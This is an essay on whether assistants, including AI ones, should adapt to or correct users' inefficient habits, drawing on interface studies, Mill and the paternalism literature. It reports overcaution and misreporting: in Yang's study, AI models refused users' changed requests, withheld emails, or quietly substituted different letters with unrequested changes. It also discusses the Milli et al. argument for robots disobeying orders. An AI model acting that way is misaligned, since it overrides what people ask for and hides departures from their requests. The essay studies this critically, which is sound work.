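# When an AI helper should work around a person's inefficient habits and when it should correct them

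## Why people keep using slow methods, and what a helper can do about it

People often do familiar tasks in ways that take longer, cost more or go wrong more often than another method open to them. A helper, human or machine, has to decide whether to adapt to the habit or try to change it. A growing share of help now comes from machines, such as AI assistants that watch a screen, robots that share a workbench, and planning programs that tell drivers and warehouse staff what to do next. The choice is an ethical one because it concerns how far to respect another person's way of doing things. But it depends largely on measurable facts: how much worse the habit is than the alternative, whether the person knows of the alternative, and whether they would switch if they did.

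*From Sufficient to Efficient Usage* (Bhavnani and John, 1997) describes an earlier study in which Nilsen and colleagues followed 26 business students through 16 months of using Lotus 1-2-3, a leading spreadsheet program of the time. One test task called for five columns of one width and a sixth of a different width. This takes only two commands, one to set all the columns to the common width and another to change the exception. Six of the seven experts in the study used this method. Among the 14 students who completed every test task correctly, 12 changed the columns one at a time, which more than doubled the keystrokes. These students were practised users, and their slower method still produced the right widths.

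### What makes a habit inefficient

A habitual inefficiency is a consistent way of doing a task that performs worse, by some stated measure, than another method the person could use. This definition excludes one-off slips and comparisons with methods the person can't in fact use. For someone whose hands shake, for example, dragging the mouse across six columns may be the slow way. The measure has to be stated because "inefficient" means very little without one. Bhavnani and John count one strategy as more efficient than another if it improves some aspect of performance on the same task, and they add that the value of the improvement depends on how much the user cares about that aspect.

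People usually judge a method's efficiency by time, effort, errors and risk, and these measures can disagree. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 hired workers with four AI agent systems on the same 16 tasks, from data analysis to design. The people worked by hand in ordinary programs, while the agents wrote code for nearly everything, even the design work. The agents finished at least 88% faster, but their work was worse, and they sometimes invented data to produce a plausible result. AI agents have improved a great deal since, so the numbers are dated, but a slower method can still produce better work.

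Some of the hired workers used AI tools themselves. Those who fitted the tools into their existing way of working were 24.3% faster, while those who used AI to automate the work were slowed down by 17.7%, largely because they had to check and debug the output. A method can therefore seem faster than it is when the time spent checking is left out.

Whether a method is inefficient also depends on who is judging it. A warehouse manager may judge a packing method by parcels per hour, while the packer judges it by how sore their shoulders get. Packers who depart from the algorithm's instructions also sometimes know something about the goods that isn't in its data.

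Some habits look wasteful but take no extra time. In *The Acquisition and Asymmetric Transfer of Interactive Routines* (Gray and Veksler, 2005), 32 students programmed a simulated DVD recorder. They set a show's start time in one row and its end time in another, with separate settings for the hour, tens of minutes and minutes. Students with the plain version mostly filled in one row and then the other. In a second version, students had to press a button above each column before using it, so they learned to save presses by working down the columns, start hour and then end hour. After four shows, the experimenters removed the column buttons for half of these students, who kept working down the columns for the remaining four shows even though it no longer saved presses. Their times were statistically no different from those of students who had worked along the rows from the start, so a helper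 concerned only with time would have had no reason to correct the habit, even though it might have looked like a bad one.

### Why the habits last

The simplest explanation is that people do not know the better way. *The Strategic Use of Complex Computer Systems* (Bhavnani and John, 2000) offers a good deal of support for this. Of the 26 books it reviewed on computer-aided design (CAD), the software that architects draw with, only two went beyond the commands for simple tasks. Architects are also unlikely to learn from the finished work. Drawing on paper in the wrong order visibly smudges the sheet, but a CAD drawing prints out clean whatever the method, so neither the architect nor anyone else in the office has a reason to ask how it was made.

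But people sometimes use slow methods even when they know faster ones. One architect in Bhavnani and John's study, with more than two years on the system, had to clear the lines of ceiling panels away from 21 air vents in a drawing. He spent about half an hour cutting and then trimming the lines one at a time, and left errors. He could have used a command to fence off an area and then deleted everything inside it in one step. He knew the command, because the researchers had seen him use it on other jobs. They estimated that it would have reduced the time for a typical group of three vents by 71%. Bhavnani and John rejected the idea that such users don't care about speed, partly because an architect in the same office had told them that "anything that saves time is of value to us", though that was only a remark in conversation.

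John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson had named this pattern the paradox of the active user in 1987. People come to a program with work to finish, and their wish to get on with it keeps them from learning the program properly, even though learning it would let them finish more. Carroll and Rosson called this the production bias. They also described an assimilation bias, the tendency to understand a new tool through an old one. Somebody used to a typewriter, for example, treats a word processor as a typewriter with a screen and misses what is new in it. The architect with the vents is a fair example of this bias. He had spent years working with pencil and eraser, where doing all the erasing before the redrawing saves swapping tools. He kept that order on the computer, where the reason for it no longer applied.

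In *Resolving the Paradox of the Active User* (2004), Wai-Tat Fu and Wayne Gray looked for what the preferred slow methods have in common. Their data, as Gray and Veksler recount, covered people who were not beginners, with 20 and 40 hours of practice on one system and two years on another. The slow methods were general procedures, well practised and usable in many places. They also consisted of low-effort steps that each changed something on the screen at once, which showed the person how far they had got and what to do next. Centring a title with the space bar, for example, works in almost any program, and every press moves the word a little, so the typist can stop when it looks right. The centring command is quicker, but the typist has to remember that it exists and where to find it before anything happens.

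On this account, people choose one step at a time rather than a whole method, and at each step the easy, visible option is slightly more appealing. These small choices settle into what Fu and Gray call stable suboptimal performance, a steady level that is good enough to live with but below what the person could reach.

Small differences in effort can determine which method people use. Gray and Fu (2004), in *Soft constraints in interactive behavior*, had people program a simulated video recorder while the details of the show sat in a window on the same screen. In some conditions, a grey box covered each detail until the person clicked on it, which they estimate took about 1.3 seconds. Extra effort on this scale was enough to make people rely on memory instead, even though memory led to more errors. Gray and Fu argue that people don't make this choice deliberately, because deliberating would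 take longer than the step itself. If they are right, telling people to think harder about their methods is not much use, at least while they are working.

The DVD recorder experiment also supports this. When the experimenters added the column buttons halfway through, students who had been working along the rows switched to columns almost immediately. So people readily drop a routine when they notice the extra work it causes in the very next step. People who set six column widths by hand never notice the extra work that way, because each step goes fine.

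Practice then strengthens the habit. Someone who has used a method for years can do it quickly and without thought, while a better method can easily be slower on the day they first try it. In *The Essence of Interaction in Boundedly Complex, Dynamic Task Environments*, Gray, Lindstedt and colleagues give the example of people who type by looking at the keys and set out to learn touch-typing. The typists go back to their old method mainly because changing takes effort and slows them down while they learn. Gray and colleagues also quote the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who recognised in 1913 that people who stop improving in this way might have a good reason: "the rise, in and of itself, may not be worth the time required". Commuters who settle on a route after trying too few others have a related problem, but they never find out how good the alternatives were.

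### When the slow way is the sensible one

Whether a faster method is worth learning depends largely on how often the person will use it. If it saves 4 seconds per use and takes 20 minutes (1,200 seconds) to learn, the person needs 300 uses to recover the learning time. Someone who does the task 30 times a day reaches that point in 10 working days. Someone who does it twice a week needs 150 weeks, or nearly three years, and by then the software may have changed. In general, the number of uses needed is L/s, where L is the time spent learning and s is the time saved per use.

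The calculation should also include the dip in speed that sends typists back to the old way. If the new method is 6 seconds slower than the old one for the first 60 uses, the learner loses another 360 seconds, and break-even moves out to 450 uses. But if a helper finds the right command and demonstrates it in one minute, and the person picks it up straight away, they break even after 15 uses.

| Cost of learning | Uses to break even | At 30 uses a day | At two uses a week |
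|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 300 | 10 working days | 150 weeks |
| 20 minutes, then 60 slower uses | 450 | 15 working days | 225 weeks |
| 1 minute, with a helper's demonstration | 15 | Half a working day | 7 to 8 weeks |

A student who rarely sets column widths and has never looked for a shortcut may not be making a mistake. A helper that has detected a slow method still needs to know how often this person does the task and how much time and effort they would need to change methods.

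Some habits are clearly worth changing, though. Bhavnani and John watched an experienced CAD user draw two L-shaped outlines, mirror images of each other, both filled with the dots and triangles that stand for concrete. He drew the first outline, mirrored it, and then had to fill both, copying the dots and triangles by hand from a shape nearby. Had he filled the first outline before mirroring it, the program would have produced the second one complete. The researchers modelled both methods with GOMS, which adds up standard times for keystrokes, pointing movements and mental steps. The better order, together with the program's automatic filling, cut the modelled time by almost 40%. The estimated saving for the architect with the 21 vents was larger, at 71%. If that held for the whole job, he would have finished about 20 minutes sooner, so a single use would have made up for all the time spent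 learning in the example above. He already knew the command, so he didn't need to spend that time.

One objection to figures like these is that the models leave out the effort of choosing a strategy. Somebody has to notice that the task is repetitive and think of the grouping command. Bhavnani and John answer that this effort is negligible for jobs as regular as the vents, because the architect knew from the start that every vent had to be clear. That seems right. They concede that a cathedral takes more planning, because it has symmetries within symmetries and the architect has to work out the structure before drawing anything. They expect the savings to outweigh the planning even then, but they had not modelled such a task.

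The effort of learning a faster method also depends on when it is taught. Bhavnani and John describe a seven-week computing course at Carnegie Mellon University in which one group of first-year students learned the usual commands and another learned the same commands along with strategies for combining them. Both versions took the same time, and the average exam scores on the commands were nearly identical, 96.07 without the strategies and 95.54 with them. Somebody who is already learning the program can therefore learn the efficient way with little extra effort. A year later, the same person may have a deadline that afternoon and little time for the lesson, and that is usually when a helper encounters the habit.

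### What a helper can do

Suppose an assistant in a spreadsheet program detects that its user is setting six column widths one by one. It has roughly six options, listed here in order of force.

1. Do it the person's way: set the remaining columns one at a time, as the person was doing, and leave the method alone.
2. Mention the alternative: show a line of text explaining that two commands would do.
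3. Make the alternative the default: have the width menu apply to all columns unless the person picks out one.
4. Train: walk the person through the shorter method and have them practise it on their own sheet.
5. Insist: keep coming back to the shorter method, or hold off from helping with the longer one, so that the person has to push to get their way.
6. Override: use the shorter method whatever the person chose or ordered.

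Doing it the person's way accommodates the habit, and everything else on the list is an attempt to correct it. Changing the default is a nudge, meaning that it steers the choice by changing how options appear, without removing any of them or making them much costlier. The order is debatable. Training takes more of the person's time than a default does, but it happens in the open, and some people would rather sit through a lesson than have a menu quietly steer them. An override does little harm with column widths, because the result is the same either way, but it can do more harm with a wheelchair or a dose of medicine.

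Current assistants mostly intervene gently. *The Invisible Mentor* (Yan, Head and colleagues, 2025) describes one that records the screen during spreadsheet work, reconstructs what the person did, and suggests up to three faster methods after the task is over, because advice mid-task breaks concentration. It caught habits such as repeating find-and-replace and writing a separate sum formula for every month, which resemble the column-width habit from three decades earlier. Twenty regular spreadsheet users rated its suggestions as more useful than those of Microsoft's Excel Copilot, which relied on users to describe what they had been doing. A few wanted the advice while they were still working. The ratings show that people welcomed the advice, but each session lasted only an hour, so we can't tell whether they set up their next spreadsheet differently.

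There is some reason to doubt it. *Facilitating Proactive and Reactive Guidance for Decision Making on the Web* (2026) describes a trial of a web assistant that placed its suggestions at the edge of the workspace. One participant recalled, "I saw its suggestion, but I subconsciously did it manually". That is a single remark, but it fits what Fu and Gray's account would predict, since the manual step was available and easy.

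A helper can also roughly work out the break-even sum before it interrupts. The desktop assistant in *Deep Personalization* (2026) combines what is on the screen, a guess at what the user is trying to do, and a stored note of how the user likes to receive help. In one example, the user likes occasional suggestions that clearly save work but dislikes frequent notifications. While this user is still collecting meeting details, the assistant should keep quiet, because any draft would be premature. In another example, the user is partway through a long, repetitive correction of calendar entries, and the gain is large enough for the assistant to offer to correct them in bulk.

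*Having Lunch Now* (2025) raises a problem with fitting help to stated preferences, in its discussion of an agent for planning the working day. Some users do not think of breaks as part of their work. An agent that adapted to them perfectly would stop suggesting breaks, even though they may be the people who most need them.

People hold three main views on what a helper should do in such cases. The first is that it should work the person's way, because the method is theirs to choose and often rests on reasons the helper can't know. The second is that it should correct the habit whenever a better way serves the person's existing goals, since going along with the habit then makes them lose something they would rather keep. The third is that the person's own ability comes first, so any help should be judged by what they can do and decide without the helper.

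## The case for working the person's way

A helper might leave someone's method alone because the method is theirs, or because the person knows things about their own situation that the helper doesn't. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave both reasons in *On Liberty* (1859). Evidence that a habit is slow counts against only the second reason.

The first argument is from ownership. Mill wrote that if a person has a reasonable amount of common sense and experience, their way of arranging their life is the best one "because it is his own mode", even if it isn't the best in itself. He compared a life to a coat, which fits only if it is made to the person's measure or chosen from a whole warehouse, and he saw no reason to think that a life would be easier to fit.

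Mill separately argued that "the most ordinary man or woman" knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or true in general but wrong for that person.

Suppose an assistant has recorded a year of somebody's spreadsheet work. It can report how long they spent setting column widths, which they have almost certainly never counted, so the argument from knowledge fails on that point. It doesn't fail entirely, since the person may care about something the record leaves out, as the packer with sore shoulders did. But if the measurements cover everything the person cares about and the habit still comes out worse, the argument from knowledge gives the assistant no reason to work the person's way. The argument from ownership still does, because it never depended on the person's way being better.

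Mill's argument protects some habits more than others. He was writing about how people live their whole lives, and hardly anyone chooses column widths as a form of self-expression. The order in which someone washes and dresses is closer to what he meant, which may be part of why some disabled people prefer to steer an assistive robot by hand.

Mill also had little respect for unthinking habit. Anyone who does a thing merely because it is the custom "makes no choice", he wrote, and judgement, like a muscle, improves only with use. He was attacking obedience to other people's customs, but the point seems to apply to the architect who cleared his ceiling lines one at a time, in an order left over from pencil and paper. But if a helper simply swaps in a better method, the person still hasn't made a choice and only has something new to copy. Mill's remedy was advice, which others may offer or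 even "obtrude" on a person, who remains the final judge. By that standard, a helper may mention a better way and offer to teach it, but may not override the person.

Mill also argued that leaving people free benefits everyone else, because it creates "as many possible independent centres of improvement as there are individuals". If one assistant steers all its users to the best method it knows, fewer of them will stumble on a better one. Mill conceded that few people's experiments improve on established practice, so this argument supports leaving room for some odd methods, but only weakly supports protecting any particular one. None of his arguments apply when a habit mainly harms other people.

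### Why a helpful correction can still insult

Mill's argument from ownership doesn't fully explain what is wrong with correcting a harmless habit when the person ends up better off. In 2000, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin proposed that paternalism means substituting your judgement for another person's in a matter that is properly theirs to decide, whether or not you restrict what they can do. Cholbi defends a version of this account in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2016) and quotes Shiffrin's description of such guidance as an "intrusion into and insult to" the person's range of agency.

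On Cholbi's account, a paternalist puts their own judgement between another person's judgement and what that person does, because they believe their own judgement is better, at least on the matter at hand. That belief can be true. *Identity Threat* gives the example of Tina, who thinks she is better than Ursula at choosing where to study and so steers Ursula's choice. Ursula may well agree that Tina is the better judge and still resent the interference, because being the better judge doesn't entitle Tina to decide where Ursula goes.

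The typist who centres titles with the space bar is in Ursula's position if an assistant silently replaces the spaces with the centring command. The title looks just as good, and the typist may even agree that the command is better, but the assistant has made a decision that belonged to the typist. An assistant that explains the command and leaves the spaces alone does not take over that decision, and neither does one that the typist has told to tidy up the formatting.

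Cholbi argues that a reward can be paternalistic, as when A bribes B to do something for B's own good because A thinks B's judgement is inferior. A program that awards badges for using shortcuts might qualify. A helper might also be paternalistic when it accommodates a habit, for example if it doesn't mention a faster method because its designers decided that older users can't cope with new ones. This can be true even if the software has no opinion of its users. Cholbi points out that people can be paternalistic without realising it, just as they can be cruel without meaning to.

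Correction can still be justified. Cholbi treats paternalism as a strong objection that a large enough benefit can outweigh, and he thinks some forms are worse than others. Refusing a friend's birthday presents to encourage thrift, for example, intrudes less than disabling the pop-up advertisements on the friend's computer. Means paternalism, which leaves the person's goals alone, is generally milder than paternalism about the goals themselves, but it still counts against correcting someone.

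Other philosophers doubt that paternalism is insulting in any special way. Fox (2019), in *What's Special about the Insult of Paternalism?*, argues that the insult is one form of a more general lack of recognition respect, which roughly means failing to give weight to somebody's standing as a person. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) similarly defends the state, arguing that a government that acts on a justified low opinion of people's reasoning doesn't thereby lower their moral status, and that general laws stigmatise less because they single nobody out. If so, a default setting for all users should insult less than a correction based on watching one person work. The insult in the space-bar case is small on any of these accounts, but it would be harder to shrug off from a helper that corrected forty such habits a day.

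### Changing the system and leaving the person alone

Some designers of computers for disabled people have turned a similar view into rules. *Ability-Based Design* (2011), by Wobbrock, Kane and colleagues, sets out seven principles for fitting a system to what a person can do. Designers must follow two of them, which are to focus on ability rather than disability and to respond to poor performance by "changing systems, not users". The rest are recommendations, for example that interfaces should adapt to people and let them inspect and undo the adaptations.

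Wobbrock and colleagues contrast this with someone who types using a stick held in the mouth. The stick adapts the person to the keyboard, which works exactly as it does for everyone else. They object that this leaves the user to solve a problem the designer should solve. Special equipment also costs money, needs setting up and can make its user stand out. They cite research in which at most 60% of people who said they needed such technology used it.

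People with motor impairments often move the cursor towards a target fairly accurately but struggle with the small corrections at the end. Software called the Angle Mouse monitors the angles in the cursor's path and slows the cursor when the path starts to zigzag, which in effect makes the target bigger. On a combined measure of speed and accuracy, people with motor impairments did more than 10% better with the Angle Mouse than with the standard Windows mouse. It made no significant difference for people without impairments.

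These users can't steady their hands by choice, so there is no habit to correct. Wobbrock and colleagues go further, writing that a system should ideally not require people to alter "their bodies, knowledge, or behavior". Taken literally, that principle would also cover a spreadsheet user who could learn the two-command method in a minute. It is much less convincing there, because that is a small thing to ask of someone who is able to do it.

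It can be hard to tell whether a person works inefficiently out of need or habit. Wobbrock and colleagues describe an earlier system by Trewin and Pain that counted how often a typist used Caps Lock to capitalise a single letter. Some people do this because they can't hold down Shift while pressing another key, and others because they always have. The system could recommend settings such as Sticky Keys, which lets people press the keys one after the other, but it left the decision to the typist, which is sensible when the cause is unclear. Mitchell and Wobbrock (2024), in *Characterizing “Motor Ability” for Ability-Based Design*, concede that accounts of ability-based design had never precisely defined "ability", and they try to make motor ability measurable.

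### A keyboard that learns where fingers land

Touch-typists can't feel the keys on a touchscreen, so their fingers land slightly off target, in a pattern that differs from person to person. Findlater and Wobbrock (2012), in *Personalized Input*, changed how the software decides which key someone meant, instead of asking typists to aim better.

Their keyboard stores each touch with the letter it produced, but discards touches whose letters the typist deletes, since those were probably mistakes. Once it has ten touches for every key, it trains a classifier, a program that assigns each new touch to a key based on where the finger landed relative to the F and J keys and how far the fingertip moved while it was down. The keyboard retrains the classifier after every phrase. A touch on the edge of the R key can produce a T if that is where this person usually hits T.

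Twelve people compared the adaptive keyboard with an ordinary touchscreen keyboard over three sessions. They typed 12.9% faster on the adaptive one overall, and 15.2% faster by the third session. They didn't lose accuracy. The rate of uncorrected errors was 0.22%, against 0.30% on the ordinary keyboard, though both rates were too low for a meaningful statistical test.

Findlater and Wobbrock also tested a version that redrew the keys where the person's fingers had been landing, but it was no faster than the ordinary keyboard. Eight of the twelve participants complained about how it looked, and one said, "I felt I was constantly looking at my hands". Still, it got the most votes for comfort and naturalness. Seven people had trouble saying how the faster version differed from the ordinary keyboard. This seems to conflict with the idea that users should be aware of adaptations. People may need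 a way to look up what has changed more than they need to see it all the time.

*KeySense* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) accommodates another typing habit, resting all ten fingers on the keys. On an ordinary tablet, a resting finger can trigger a keystroke, so people hover and peck. KeySense treats touches that begin within a tenth of a second of each other as one intended keystroke plus some accidental contacts. It keeps the touch that reached furthest from where the fingers had recently been, and a small language model then works out the word. In the last session of a study with 12 people, participants typed 28.3 words per minute with KeySense and 26.2 on the conventional keyboard, and they found KeySense much less physically demanding.

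The habit in that case was a good one that the touchscreen had made useless, so training people out of it would have wasted years of practice. But neither adaptation makes typing on a touchscreen fast compared with a physical keyboard, on which Findlater and Wobbrock's participants typed 79.2 words per minute.

### When a helper holds people to their past

The best objection to accommodation is that a helper that has learned somebody's habits can get in the way when they want to do something different. There is now direct evidence for something close to this. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) gathered 118 public reports about how AI systems had handled a user's history or change of direction. In one, a person asked for one more image prompt as a final attempt. The assistant noted that several of the day's earlier attempts had been "final" too, called the request procrastination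 and refused.

Yang then tried to reproduce the pattern with six AI models. Each held a ten-round conversation with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee called Alex. Depending on the run, the executive stood by the decision, wavered, or came to regret it. The executive then asked for a message that went against the conversation so far, such as an offer to reinstate Alex. Out of 45 runs each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the message in 4, Kimi K2.6 in 26, GLM-5 in 34, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1-Pro in 44, and GPT-5.5 in all 45. The conversation history made the difference, since five of the models complied all 130 times when Yang gave them the same requests without it.

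Of the 197 messages that the models did write, 71 contained changes the executive hadn't requested, mostly apologies and conciliatory language. The models did worse in a second scenario, in which a founder talked through taking a company public, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. In 90 runs, they wrote that email 9 times, withheld it 45 times, and wrote an email announcing a pause or a delay the other 36 times.

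Yang tested how this affects people by putting 360 participants through an imaginary investment. Each worked on a letter urging others to back a startup, with help from an assistant whose replies Yang had scripted. The lead investor then pulled out money, and all the participants decided to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant's response to that request varied.

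| Assistant's response | Sent the cancellation | Sent a suspension instead | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% |
| Openly resisted, citing their shared history | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% |
| Questioned the decision without citing the history | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Questioned it by citing their own earlier reason | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% |
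| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |

The last row is the worrying one because three quarters of those participants sent a letter that did something other than what they had asked for, and 11 of the 45 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. They also rated this assistant as no more inclined to change their minds than the one that had just followed instructions.

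Some of the others may really have changed their minds. Even with the obedient assistant, 43.3% ended up saying they preferred a suspension, and Yang asked about their preference only after they had acted. Participants could request changes to the letter but couldn't edit it themselves, which probably made the wrong letter easier to send. Yang also studied reversed decisions, which are different from working habits. Still, an assistant that knows somebody always takes the slow, cheap train could plausibly book it again on the day they ask for the fast one.

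### Keeping the help revisable

A defender of accommodation can reply that an assistant that writes the wrong letter isn't working the person's way, because it has replaced what they just asked for with a guess about what they used to want. That is very close to what Shiffrin objected to. On this view, a habit is only evidence of how someone wants to work, and what they ask for now is better evidence. That seems right, but it is a demanding standard for the helper to meet.

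A new instruction must override the stored profile, provided the instruction is permissible. Yang adds that people shouldn't have to correct the profile first. If someone who has always set column widths one at a time asks the assistant to set them all at once, it should do so. A rule the person set themselves is different. A programmer in Yang's reports who wanted to learn had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted.

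The helper can still have a view. GPT-5.5 wrote all 45 messages about Alex, and when the executive then asked for its opinion, it always gave one based on the conversation. But nine of its messages contained unrequested changes. Yang proposes that an assistant point out any material departure from a request separately from the document, and get explicit approval before the person sends the document.

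Helpers also need to forget a person's old habits. Findlater and Wobbrock's keyboard keeps only the last 100 touches for each key, so a typist who changes style gradually retrains it. It also ignores what it has learned and goes by the keys as drawn for one keystroke after a deletion, and whenever someone types slower than one key per second, because a person doing either is probably looking at the keys and aiming. Constant updating also causes a problem, because the typist and the keyboard keep adjusting to each other. One participant's redrawn keys drifted so close together that he had difficulty using them.

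Even asking people whether they meant to change course can deter them from going ahead. In Yang's experiment, asking people first whether they wanted the assistant's view stopped about as many of them from sending their letter as open resistance did. Yang concludes that assistants should save such questions for decisions with enough at stake, which would rule out asking about column widths.

Even a helper that does all this can make a habit harder to leave by reducing the time it wastes. In the earlier example, a faster method saves 4 seconds per use and takes 300 uses to make up for the time spent switching. If a helper speeds up the old method by 3 seconds, switching saves only 1 second per use and takes 1,200 uses to make up that time. The person is better off than before but has less reason to change, which becomes a problem when they have to work without the helper. An undo button doesn't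 help them if they have never heard of the faster method. The helper can speed up the old method and still mention the new one, which Mill would have allowed.

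## The case for correcting the habit

Mill would have let a helper mention a better method and then leave the matter alone. People who favour correction think this is often too little, and their main argument is that correction can serve a goal the person already has. The architect with the 21 air vents already wanted the ceiling lines cleared, so a colleague who reminded him of the faster command wouldn't have been asking him to care about anything new.

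The argument for correcting a habit depends on four conditions. The person wants a certain result, and both the habit and a more efficient method produce it. The habit uses more of something they would rather keep, such as time, money or health, and the saving is worth more to them than the trouble of switching. If all four hold, the person loses out by their own standards whenever a helper goes along with the habit. That is a reason for the habit to change, but it doesn't settle whether the helper may change it for them.

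### Better off by their own standards

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave this argument its best-known form in their book *Nudge* (2008). They defend libertarian paternalism, which aims to steer people towards choices that make them "better off, as judged by themselves" while leaving every option open. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) explains that this phrase requires the paternalist to aim at the chooser's own idea of a better life. It was never meant to show that nudges aren't paternalistic.

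Sunstein's model is a GPS device. The driver picks the destination and the device picks the route, so any paternalism concerns only the means. In a reply with the same title, *Better off, as judged by themselves*, the economist Robert Sugden (2017) objects that a car mechanic or a gardener would then count as a paternalist too, and the word would lose any useful meaning. His objection seems right, because a driver who switches on the GPS has asked for a route and can ignore it. It would be paternalistic if the car took the motorway after the driver had chosen the coast road.

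The two agree about people with clear goals. Luke, one of Sunstein's invented characters, has heart disease and wants to take his medicines but sometimes forgets. His doctor texts him reminders, which he is glad to get, and he takes the pills. Many of the students who set column widths one at a time were probably in a similar position, since few people would object to fewer keystrokes.

They also agree that the standard can work for people who struggle with self-control, such as a smoker who wishes he had never started, but they disagree about how many people see themselves this way. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, large or small, and 70% said they did. Sugden replies that this is a very low threshold, and that Sunstein began the question by telling people that many others believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He would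 rather count the people who use tools to restrain themselves. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week, or one in 900.

The standard is less useful when a nudge creates the preference the nudge is supposed to serve. Sunstein imagines Mary, who likes the cheap health plan she gets by default. If the default had been the expensive plan, she would have liked that just as much. We can use her judgement to rule out plans she would dislike, but not to choose between these two. Sunstein suggests studying people's welfare directly in such cases, or looking at what well-informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves.

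A person's thanks after a correction are weaker evidence that the correction was right than they seem. Someone whose assistant has moved them to keyboard shortcuts may say they prefer shortcuts, but they might have said the same about menus if they had kept using them. It is better evidence if they already wanted to work faster before the assistant stepped in.

### When advice is not enough

In *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Sarah Conly defends the much stronger view that governments should sometimes force people to do what serves their own goals, for example by banning cigarettes and making people save more.

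Conly begins with a man who is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. She would tell him, and if he didn't believe her, she would grab his arm. She argues that many ordinary choices are essentially like this one, because people do things that are gravely bad for them only through an error in thinking. The usual reason for leaving people alone is that they are rational agents, well suited to running their own lives. Conly thinks psychology and behavioural economics have undermined that reason by showing how often poor reasoning keeps people from reaching their goals.

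She then considers gentler remedies. Explaining the danger would work for the antifreeze if there were time, but smokers have already heard the explanation. Making cigarettes expensive helps, yet about 20% of American adults still smoked when she wrote, and she thinks most of them probably wished they didn't. She thinks nudges give us "the worst of both worlds" because they manipulate people instead of respecting their reasoning, yet still leave the bad option open, and plenty of people take it. Since the gentler remedies fall short, she turns to force. Conly doubts that there is a natural line between acceptable and unacceptable paternalism, so she would weigh each measure's benefits against its drawbacks, including how people feel about the interference.

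Conly responds to the charge of disrespect by arguing that estimating someone's abilities accurately isn't disrespectful. This doesn't quite answer Shiffrin's complaint, which holds even when the paternalist is the better judge. Conly also argues that letting someone ruin their life for the sake of their autonomy shows little respect for human life. That argument is persuasive in the antifreeze case, but an inefficient spreadsheet habit doesn't put anyone's life at stake.

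Conly's test would probably rule out overriding most everyday habits, because saving someone 4 seconds usually won't outweigh the annoyance of having a program take over. She is also defending laws passed by an elected government, and says she doesn't want individuals interfering with each other. A company that sells an assistant has no mandate from voters. Her argument supports a helper that stops someone from taking a dangerous dose much better than one that forces them to use shortcuts.

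### When disobeying an order serves the person better

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives a mathematical argument for not always doing what people say. It models a person who gives orders to a robot, which can be any autonomous system. The robot is meant to benefit the person, but only the person knows their own preferences. In each round the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else.

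The preferences are weights on the features of an action, such as its speed and price, and the action's value to the person is the sum of its weighted features. People in the model usually order the best action but sometimes make mistakes, and the more value a mistake would lose, the less often they make it. The probability that they order action a is proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), where Q(a) is the value of the action and β measures how error-prone they are. A person nearly always orders the best action when β is near zero and orders almost at random when β is very large. The robot estimates the person's preferences from their orders, a method called inverse reinforcement learning, and then takes the action that is best according to that estimate.

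For example, a commuter might tell an assistant which train to book each working day. If they care about time, the fast train is worth 10 points to them and the slow train 0. If they care about money, these values are reversed. The assistant initially treats the two preferences as equally likely. If β is 7.2, the commuter orders the train they prefer 80% of the time, because exp(10/7.2) is about 4, making the right order four times as likely as the wrong one.

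Each order for the fast train therefore multiplies the odds that the person cares about time by 4, and each order for the slow train divides them by 4. After four fast orders and then a slow one, the odds are 64 to 1 that they care about time. On the fifth day, an obedient assistant books the slow train, while one that acts on its estimate books the fast train, for an expected gain of 10 × 64/65 − 10 × 1/65, or about 9.7 points.

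In this example, acting on the estimate means following the majority of the orders so far. The advantage grows as the orders accumulate.

| Orders so far, including today's | Obedient assistant books the right train | Inferring assistant books the right train | Average gain per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| 3 | 80% | 89.6% | 0.96 points |
| 5 | 80% | 94.2% | 1.42 points |
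| 11 | 80% | 98.8% | 1.88 points |

Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot's model of a person is correct, acting on its best estimate of what the person wants never does worse on average than obeying, and does better unless the person makes no mistakes. The advantage is eventually larger with error-prone people, although the robot takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are less informative.

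The proof helps less with habits than it first appears to, because the model treats mistakes as random, while a habit repeats the same choice every time. Suppose a commuter would much rather save time but has ordered the slow train for years without thinking about it. After just three orders, the assistant would put the odds at 64 to 1 that the commuter cares about money, and would keep booking the slow train. To discover the mistake, it would need evidence from other choices, such as the commuter paying for taxis to save ten minutes, or a better model of habits. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people's mistakes don't follow their formula, and they call for research on other models.

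### What the robot's model leaves out

The proof also requires the robot's list of features to be complete. Suppose the person who orders the fast train four days out of five never makes a mistake. On the fifth day a friend travels on the slow train, so that day the slow train is worth 10 points and the fast train is worth 0. The assistant's model includes only time and money, so it treats the slow orders as slips and, once it has seen enough orders, books the fast train every day. It then averages 8 points a trip, while an obedient assistant earns 10. Disobedience therefore loses 2 points a trip here, whereas it gained up to 2 in the earlier example, even though the person orders each train about as often in both.

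Milli and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. Robots disobeyed too often when their models of human preferences lacked relevant features, and could do worse than robots that simply followed orders. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct features, but still did better than fully obedient robots. Giving a robot too many features is therefore much safer than giving it too few.

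They also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one separately. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. Robots with this safeguard did better when their models were missing features, and no worse when they weren't. But it wouldn't have helped with the friend on the train, because an order for the slow train makes sense from somebody who cares about money.

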